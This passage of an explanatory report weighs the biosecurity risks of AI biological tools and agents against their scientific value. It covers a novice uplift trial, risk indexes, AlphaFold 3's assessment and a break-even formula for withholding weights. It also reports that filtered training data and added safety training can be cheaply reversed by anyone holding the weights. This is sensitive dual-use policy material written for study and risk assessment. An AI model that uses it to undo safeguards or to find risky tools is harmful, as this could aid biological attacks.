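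A design tool might have helped the cult less, because using one well takes skill in both molecular biology and computing. Sandbrink worried more about what experts could do with one. Some scientists think natural pathogens face an evolutionary trade-off between how easily they spread and how much harm they do, and a skilled group with good enough tools might design a pathogen that avoids it. Governments might also take more interest in biological weapons if they could predict their effects. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops.

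Sandbrink considered the worst case unlikely because very few people want to cause indiscriminate harm and designing a new pathogen would take many rounds of laboratory testing.

The distinction affects whom a release restriction would stop. Sandbrink expected access controls to work fairly well for language models, since the people who gain most from a chatbot are the least able to get around a restriction. Skilled groups are harder to stop because they may have a legitimate reason to use a biological model, or may know how to obtain or build one. Sandbrink still wanted developers to consider structured access for the riskiest design tools, partly because he expected language models to make those tools much easier to use.

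### Agents that run biological tools

An AI agent is a language model that can plan a task and run other software to complete it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, reports that agents can already choose and run biological tools in simple cases. Chan and colleagues report that every agent tested on ABC-Bench beat the median human expert at three kinds of task, including designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tests how well language models use protein design software, suggests that the best models reduce the expertise needed for large parts of a project to design viral proteins.

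These tests measured what agents can do on a computer. Some of the language models in the ABLE tests refused the tasks. The ABLE study did not compare people working with and without a language model, and left that for later work. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much chat interfaces help people use biological tools, and they consider the effect on overall risk unclear.

Even so, a developer can no longer assume that a model is safe to publish because it is hard to use. Someone who could not have installed a specialist model in 2023 may be able to have an agent run it today, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The Frontier Model Forum adds that agents may increasingly be able to imitate restricted tools using published papers and open software. That would shorten the delay a developer gains by withholding a model.

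### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The early evidence on language models was weak. Sandbrink describes a 2023 exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots for an hour to gather information relevant to causing a pandemic. They found a good deal, but no comparison group used only a search engine, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much better test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks, both groups worked in a laboratory without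 teachers on five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using low-risk materials.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The language models seemed to help people get started. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with language models reached that step. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at the task of keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and those with language models took about six days less. But the models often gave wrong answers when participants needed particular DNA sequences or chemicals. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching someone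 else do them.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, but not against a moderate one.

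The trial is poor evidence about skilled users or later systems. People with university training in biology may gain more because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Language models have improved a great deal since August 2025, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants also received materials and equipment that an attacker would have to obtain.

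Novices gained far more when they worked only on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eight sets of such tasks, in which people with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. A biological AI model also produces its results on a computer, so a novice who downloads one would still have to do the laboratory work that most participants in the trial failed to complete. This is somewhat reassuring about novices, but not about experts with a working laboratory.

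### What experts could gain

No comparable trial has tested how much biological AI models help experts, so the evidence comes mainly from demonstrations and expert judgement. In the most striking demonstration, researchers used an AI model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made the viruses and showed that they could infect and kill *E. coli*. According to Bengio and colleagues, this was the first use of generative AI to design at the scale of a whole genome. It shows that models can help design a working virus, but designing one that infects people could be much harder, and the team had the skills and laboratory to test its designs.

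Peppin et al. (2025) reviewed the research on language models and biological tools. They considered many of the studies speculative or methodologically weak, and concluded that the models then available did not pose an immediate risk. Their criticism is fair, but weak studies of a risk don't show that the risk is small. The review also came out before most of the work on agents.

RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the AI-enabled biological tools that deserve most concern. They found 1,131 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced, in eight categories such as protein engineering and vaccine design (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They scored each of the 57 on what someone could do by misusing it, and on how mature and available it was.

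RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as "Red", meaning high concern. Several of these could predict changes that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Another 15 were "Amber", meaning they need a closer individual look, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. Bengio and colleagues report that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source.

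Because availability counted towards the score, an open tool could rank above an equally capable restricted one. The high share of open tools among the 13 may therefore partly result from the scoring. The index also doesn't estimate marginal risk, so a tool could be rated Red even if an equally good one were already free to download.

The index still gives developers a starting point, because it suggests that concern should focus on a minority of tools. The 57 tools came from 24 countries, so no single government could regulate them all. Most had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and RAND is building an observatory to update the ratings as new tools emerge, with a calculator that developers can use to assess their own models.

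Governments have also looked for simpler ways to identify risky models, such as the amount of computing used to train them. Peppin et al. describe a US executive order, since rescinded, that set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other AI models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* doubts that this approach suits biology. Training compute is a good guide to what a chatbot can do, but it may not be for a biological model. A small model trained on unusually good measurements of dangerous viruses could be more worrying than a huge one trained on ordinary proteins.

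Steph Guerra, who led a more recent RAND study, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI was advancing very fast in biology but "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra is more worried about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about tools that drug companies keep private.

### DeepMind's assessment of AlphaFold 3

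Developers who publish a biological model have to judge its marginal risk themselves, and few have explained how they did so. Google DeepMind explained its assessment of AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, by Griffin, Howard and colleagues, concluded that the model did not cause a "material uplift" in risk compared with other readily available structure-prediction tools.

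One of the company's teams worked with the model's developers and outside experts to list possible harms and benefits and judge how likely and serious each was. An internal council then reviewed the assessment. While developing AlphaFold over the years, the company consulted more than 50 experts in fields such as virology, DNA synthesis and national security. It also compared AlphaFold 3 with what people could already use, including other AI tools and the Protein Data Bank, which contains experimental structures from viruses and other pathogens.

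This baseline was sensible because anyone could already look up many pathogen proteins or run AlphaFold 2, so an attacker who wanted a protein's structure often had other ways to get it. Griffin and colleagues also point out that AlphaFold 3 predicts structures and does not design new proteins. The distinction is not absolute, though, since researchers have designed proteins by running an earlier version of AlphaFold in reverse.

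Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind this conclusion, because Griffin and colleagues give no test results, do not say how large an increase in risk would have been "material", and do not report whether any of the experts disagreed. The company also had a commercial interest in launching the model, and Jumper, one of Griffin's co-authors, is a senior author of the AlphaFold 3 paper. The company may still be right, and it knows the model better than anyone else.

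The choice of baseline also helped the company, because the best open structure predictor at the time was arguably its own AlphaFold 2. The comparison therefore measured only the latest step in a series of releases. AlphaFold 3's most important new ability was predicting how proteins fit together with other kinds of molecules, and the published assessment has no separate comparison for that.

The assessment accompanied the launch of AlphaFold Server, where the company could limit and monitor use. It did not discuss whether publishing the weights would be equally safe. Griffin and colleagues describe the server's block on some viral sequences as an experiment to prepare for more powerful models, which fits their view that AlphaFold 3 itself posed little extra risk.

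An assessment of marginal risk also needs to specify the attacker. A structure predictor might save an experienced virologist months of work but be useless to a novice. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers state in advance how much skill, knowledge, money, time, equipment and organisation they assume an attacker has. Otherwise, two developers can reach opposite conclusions about similar models because they assumed different attackers. Griffin and colleagues listed modelling potential attackers as future work.

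The AI company Reflection was more specific when it assessed its language model Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether an early version of Beam helped novices plan a hypothetical biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. Nobody had access to a laboratory. Reflection named its baseline, type of attacker and measure of success, which was a list of 14 things a workable plan should contain. But it acknowledges that the trial was small, covered a single pathogen and produced no statistically significant result. A trial this small can easily miss a difference that matters, so finding none would not show that a release was safe.

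### Safeguards are rare

Most developers of biological models do not report any risk assessment. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release, and 2.3% had a documented test for dangerous abilities. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard, such as a filter on outputs, a restriction on who may use the model, or dangerous sequences left out of the training data.

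Even these figures overstate how often biologists use safeguards, because Epoch AI's count included leading general language models. Of those, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% (roughly 17) of the other models.

The lack of risk assessments is more worrying than the low percentage of models with safeguards. Some models, such as one that predicts whether a drug will dissolve in water, do not need a biosecurity safeguard, but a developer who has never looked for a danger cannot know whether one is needed. Epoch AI may also have missed some safeguards, because it used language models to extract most of the information from published papers and checked by hand only the 72 most notable models and those that appeared to have safeguards. It left the details of safeguards out of the public database and offers them to people with a legitimate interest, which is a small example of withholding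 part of an output.

The count also suggests that fewer biological models are open than people commonly believe. Bengio and colleagues say that most biological AI tools are open-weight, but Epoch AI found published weights for only about 23% of the models it counted, and code for running the model for about 58%. Many developers seem to publish the method and leave others to train their own version, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaMissense. They probably do this more often because they lack time than because they are cautious.

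A few open models can still have a wide influence. Epoch AI found 253 models adapted from existing ones, including 58 adapted from ESM-2, a family of protein language models that Meta released openly. A safeguard in a popular model could therefore affect many later ones, if it survives the adaptation.

### Training without viral proteins

A protein language model learns by filling in missing amino acids in millions of sequences. If a developer removes viral proteins from those sequences, the model should be worse at predicting the effects of changes to a viral protein. Anyone who downloads the published weights can remove a filter on users' requests, but removing it would not restore an ability that the weights lack.

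The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, an open model of DNA, without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3-open. In the company's comparison, ESM3-open was much worse than an unfiltered version at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but almost as good on other proteins. The filter's effect on Evo 2 is harder to judge because nobody knows how well the model would have done without it.

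Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested the method more systematically. They trained ESM-2-type models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on all the data and others on versions with different sets of viral proteins removed. They then tested how well each model could fill in missing amino acids, predict the effects of mutations, and identify which distant parts of a protein touch.

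For mutations, they compared each model's ranking with laboratory measurements, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The table shows how much this correlation rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| All except viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

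Increasing the size of the filtered models improved their performance on viral proteins only about a third as much as usual. Their performance on other proteins improved nearly as much as usual, so the filter would make little difference to a biologist studying human enzymes. The widest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, excluded only 4.8% of the training entries.

The filter was also more effective in larger models. Small models predict viral proteins poorly even when trained on them, so they have little ability to lose. The same reasoning may explain why the loss varied between viruses. Most of it occurred in retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best, while some other families showed almost no loss in predictions about mutations. A developer who filters training data therefore can't assume that the model is equally weak on every virus.

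Maiwald and colleagues also found that someone with the weights could reverse the loss cheaply, even in the largest model.

Filtering has a similar weakness in language models. It is among the most durable safeguards for open models, but it would not stop a capable and determined person. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues removed dual-use material from the training data of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Restoring the missing knowledge took far more computing than undoing safety training added afterwards does. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring it would also be cheap today for someone with the right data and skills.

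The study of protein models has its own limits. Maiwald and colleagues used a single type of model, trained each model only once, and gave it less training time than the original ESM-2 had. Longer training might have increased the effect of filtering. They measured how well a model predicts viral proteins, but nobody has worked out how much a given improvement in prediction would help someone cause harm. They published their findings but withheld the models, the data and part of the code.

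Their results give some support to the controls on new pathogen data that Bloomfield and colleagues propose. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the models' performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that a model needs data on a virus's own family to predict its proteins well. If access to data on a newly studied family stayed restricted, it would be harder to restore a filtered model's performance on that family. But the sequences of most known viruses are already public.

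Filtering also removes predictions that virologists and vaccine researchers need. Researchers have tried a different method in language models that might avoid this problem. During training, they confine the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters, which they can then delete. One training run therefore produces two versions, and a developer could publish the one without the knowledge and offer the complete one to vetted researchers through managed access.

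## Comparing the options in one calculation

A developer choosing between publishing outputs and publishing weights must weigh lost scientific benefit against avoided harm, and simple arithmetic shows which facts matter most. The harm is harder to think about than the benefit because the same publication can help both attackers and defenders.

### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They concluded that the answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can act on it.

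They wrote during the argument over GPT-2, when people on both sides were borrowing ideas from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often improves security, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Some knowledge, such as the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, barely helps defenders at all.

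Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A new idea mainly helps experts who had almost reached it themselves, while model weights mainly help people who could not afford to train the model. A developer can also ask who would be able to use a table of outputs but could not have produced it.

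| Question | Table of outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have got it anyway? | Yes, if they can run an equally good model, unless the table includes laboratory results or an expert's selection | Yes, if an equivalent is free to download or they can train one |
| Can attackers use it? | Reading it takes little skill, but it answers only the questions the publisher chose | Running it takes some skill, which AI agents increasingly supply, and it answers any question of its type |
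| Can defenders act on it? | Yes, if it reveals a weakness they can repair | Yes, if they can run the model and a remedy exists |

By these tests, AlphaMissense's table of human variants is of little use to attackers, while a list of new poisons would help attackers and hardly anyone else.

Shevlane and Dafoe considered only the security benefits of publishing, and warned that their framework should be just one part of the decision. For a model that helps doctors diagnose sick children, the other benefits are the main reason to publish anything.

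### The break-even formula

Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring benefits worth *B* and expected harm of *R* each year, both measured in the same units and compared with publishing nothing. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Publishing only the outputs would bring a share *s* of the benefit and a share *q* of the harm. After *T* years someone else releases an equivalent open model, after which the developer's choice makes no difference.

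Until then, a developer who publishes only outputs deprives science of (1 − *s*)*BT* and prevents harm of (1 − *q*)*RT*. Publishing only outputs is therefore better when

(1 − *q*)*RT* > (1 − *s*)*BT*.

*T* appears on both sides, so it cancels. If *q* is less than 1, outputs alone are better whenever

*R* > (1 − *s*)*B* / (1 − *q*).

As an invented example, let *B* = 100, *s* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.1. Withholding the weights then loses 30 a year in scientific benefit and prevents 0.9*R* of harm, so the two are equal when *R* is about 33. If *R* is 50, withholding prevents 45 of harm and loses 30 of benefit, a net gain of 15 a year. The total gain is 30 if others take two years to rebuild the model, but only 7.5 if they take six months. A quicker rebuild reduces the lost benefit and the prevented harm in the same proportion, so it makes the decision less important without changing which option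 is better. "Someone else will publish it soon" is therefore a weak argument for releasing the weights.

The developer could also publish nothing. Publishing only outputs is better than publishing nothing when *sB* is greater than *qR*, which in this example means *R* is below 700. Publishing only outputs can be the best of the three choices only if *s* is greater than *q*, meaning that the outputs account for a larger share of the benefit than of the harm.

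### Variant scores, protein designs and a dangerous shortlist

The table below uses invented values of *s* and *q* for different kinds of output. *B* is 100 in every row, although real models differ greatly in how useful they are.

| Published output | *s* | *q* | Better than weights if *R* is | Better than nothing if *R* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for human variants | 0.9 | 0.05 | above 11 | below 1,800 |
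| The example above | 0.7 | 0.1 | above 33 | below 700 |
| Designs from a protein-design model | 0.1 | 0.05 | above 95 | below 200 |
| A shortlist of hazardous designs | 0.2 | 1.5 | never | below 13 |

For human variants, even a fairly small risk justifies withholding the weights, because doctors lose little without them. A table of old designs is a poor substitute for a protein-design model, so the expected harm has to be almost as large as the model's whole benefit before releasing only the outputs becomes the better choice.

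Hosted access may suit a design model better. Suppose it delivers 80% of the benefit and 20% of the harm of publishing the weights, and vetting users costs 10 a year. If *R* is 50, hosting yields 80 − 10 − 10 = 60 a year, compared with 50 for publishing the weights and 7.5 for publishing only designs. If *R* is 20, publishing the weights is better, yielding 80 a year compared with 66 for hosting.

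The value of *q* exceeds 1 when a table contains dangerous work that the model would not do for its user, such as laboratory tests of its designs. Publishing such a table and withholding the weights would do more harm and help science less than publishing the weights without the table. Removing the hazardous entries is usually better, since it can reduce *q* sharply while barely changing *s*.

The shares may also change after publication. If people can train a good copy of the model on the published table, *q* rises and *T* gets shorter.

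### When the length of the delay matters

*T* matters again if withholding has a fixed cost. The developer may have to pay lawyers and build a website, and other groups may spend large sums recreating the model, as OpenFold's backers did. If the total fixed cost is *K*, withholding is worthwhile only when

*T* > *K* / [(1 − *q*)*R* − (1 − *s*)*B*],

assuming the expression in square brackets is positive. In the example with *R* = 50, withholding gains 15 a year. A fixed cost of 10 therefore takes eight months to recover. If others rebuild the model in six months, the developer has spent 10 to gain 7.5, and might as well have published the weights. The first fully open substitute for AlphaFold 3 took only slightly longer, so a delay this short is realistic for a popular model.

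Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument. They think researchers should ignore the chance that somebody else will publish and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every developer publishes because it expects others to do so soon, the prediction comes true because developers acted on it. This objection is good when a few cautious groups could build the model, but weaker when many groups are already rebuilding it and don't intend to withhold it.

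The formula also assumes that attackers and scientists wait equally long for a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a government agency or criminal group may be able to steal a model, distil it or buy access through a middleman, while defenders with less money have to wait. Suppose attackers find a substitute in six months and scientists in two years. With *R* = 50, withholding prevents 45 × 0.5 = 22.5 of harm and forgoes 30 × 2 = 60 of scientific benefit. The break-even *R* rises from 33 to 133. Casual attackers may have no other source, so withholding could still stop them for the whole period.

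Delay is more valuable if people use it to build defences. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to improve screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment or expand disease monitoring. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends reducing the harm a capability causes once it has spread, because controlling its spread gets harder as more developers can build it.

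Suppose defences take ten months to build and then reduce *R* from 50 to 20. Withholding the weights gains 15 a year until the defences are ready, or 12.5 in total. After that it loses 12 a year, because it prevents only 18 of harm while science still loses 30. The developer should therefore publish the weights after ten months. If it withheld them for two years, the later losses would cancel the earlier gain.

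A developer can also give defenders the model early. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) modelled a race between software makers repairing flaws and attackers exploiting them. A better AI model helped the defenders when they got it first, but not when both sides got it at the same time, because defenders have to test each repair and wait for users to install it. The paper's estimates of what each side could do came from a panel of language models. Most weaknesses in biology are also harder to repair than software.

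A head start helps little if defenders are slow. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to protect themselves and attackers need three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then has about an 11% chance of working, and an unlimited one would barely raise that chance.

### The value of waiting

A developer can publish weights later but can't recall them once they are published, so waiting has a value that the break-even formula leaves out. Economists have studied this value since 1974 and call it quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible action.

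Suppose again that *B* = 100, *s* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.1, but that *R* has an 80% chance of being 10 and a 20% chance of being 110. The average is 30, just below the break-even point, so publishing the weights looks slightly better, with an average yield of 70 a year compared with 67 for outputs alone. But suppose also that a year of testing would reveal the true value of *R*, and that others need four years to rebuild the model.

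Publishing only outputs during the year of testing loses 3. If *R* turns out to be 10, the developer then releases the weights. If *R* is 110, continuing to withhold them is better by 69 a year for the remaining three years, or 207 in total. A one-in-five chance of gaining 207 is worth about 41, so waiting is better by about 38. But if others rebuilt the model within the first year, the developer would lose 3 and gain nothing.

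This depends on learning something while waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that the original argument assumed information would arrive with time, whatever people decided. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the same assumption about AI. They conclude that even a society that cares only about the average outcome should adopt a risky technology gradually, because some uses may be impossible to reverse.

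Gans (2024) replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that some harms appear only when people use a technology. In that case, people learn little by waiting, and faster adoption can be better, especially if they can reverse it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by waiting and through use. They propose that regulators limit how fast a company may expand a technology and adjust the limit as they learn more.

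Before releasing a biological model, a developer can compare its performance on pathogen proteins with that of free tools, but laboratory tests cannot show how thousands of strangers would use it. The developer can learn this by offering hosted access, which therefore fits Gans's argument better than publishing the weights does.

### Rare disasters and unequal shares

*R* is an average, but the worst harms from biology are rare and extreme. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster with a loss of 500,000 gives an *R* of 50. Even if that estimate were right, the chance of no disaster in the first ten years would be 99.9%, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the release had been safe. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that some people would give up more than the average loss to avoid such a disaster.

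Estimates of rare harms can differ enormously. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, describes an estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths from accidents for each year that one laboratory operates. Another scientist used the same data but allowed for special precautions in his own experiments, and calculated one pandemic every 33 billion years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* puts the yearly chance of a pandemic from such research worldwide, including deliberate misuse, at between 0.016% and 0.8%, a fifty-fold range. If a developer knew only that *R* was between 5 and 250, they could not tell whether it was above or below the break-even point of 33.

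Commey tested how much such uncertainty matters by varying 13 inputs in a more detailed model. Controlled access was the best of four policies in about 8% of cases when the inputs varied over narrow ranges and in 32% when the ranges were wide. This difference shows how easily an analyst's assumptions can decide the answer, though neither percentage is the probability that controlled access is right. Several of the most important inputs have not been measured, including how long attackers and defenders each take to find a substitute.

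Adding benefits and harms together also hides who receives them. A company may earn most of the profit from a model, and patients may get better treatment, while people who have never heard of the model could die in a pandemic. Suppose *R* is 100 but the developer bears only a fifth of the harm. In the first example, withholding the weights would reduce harm to society by 90 and scientific benefit by 30. If the developer counts only its own share of the harm, it weighs a reduction of 18 against the same loss of 30, and publishes the weights. A company that earns money from hosted access may make the opposite mistake and withhold a model that society would be better off having.
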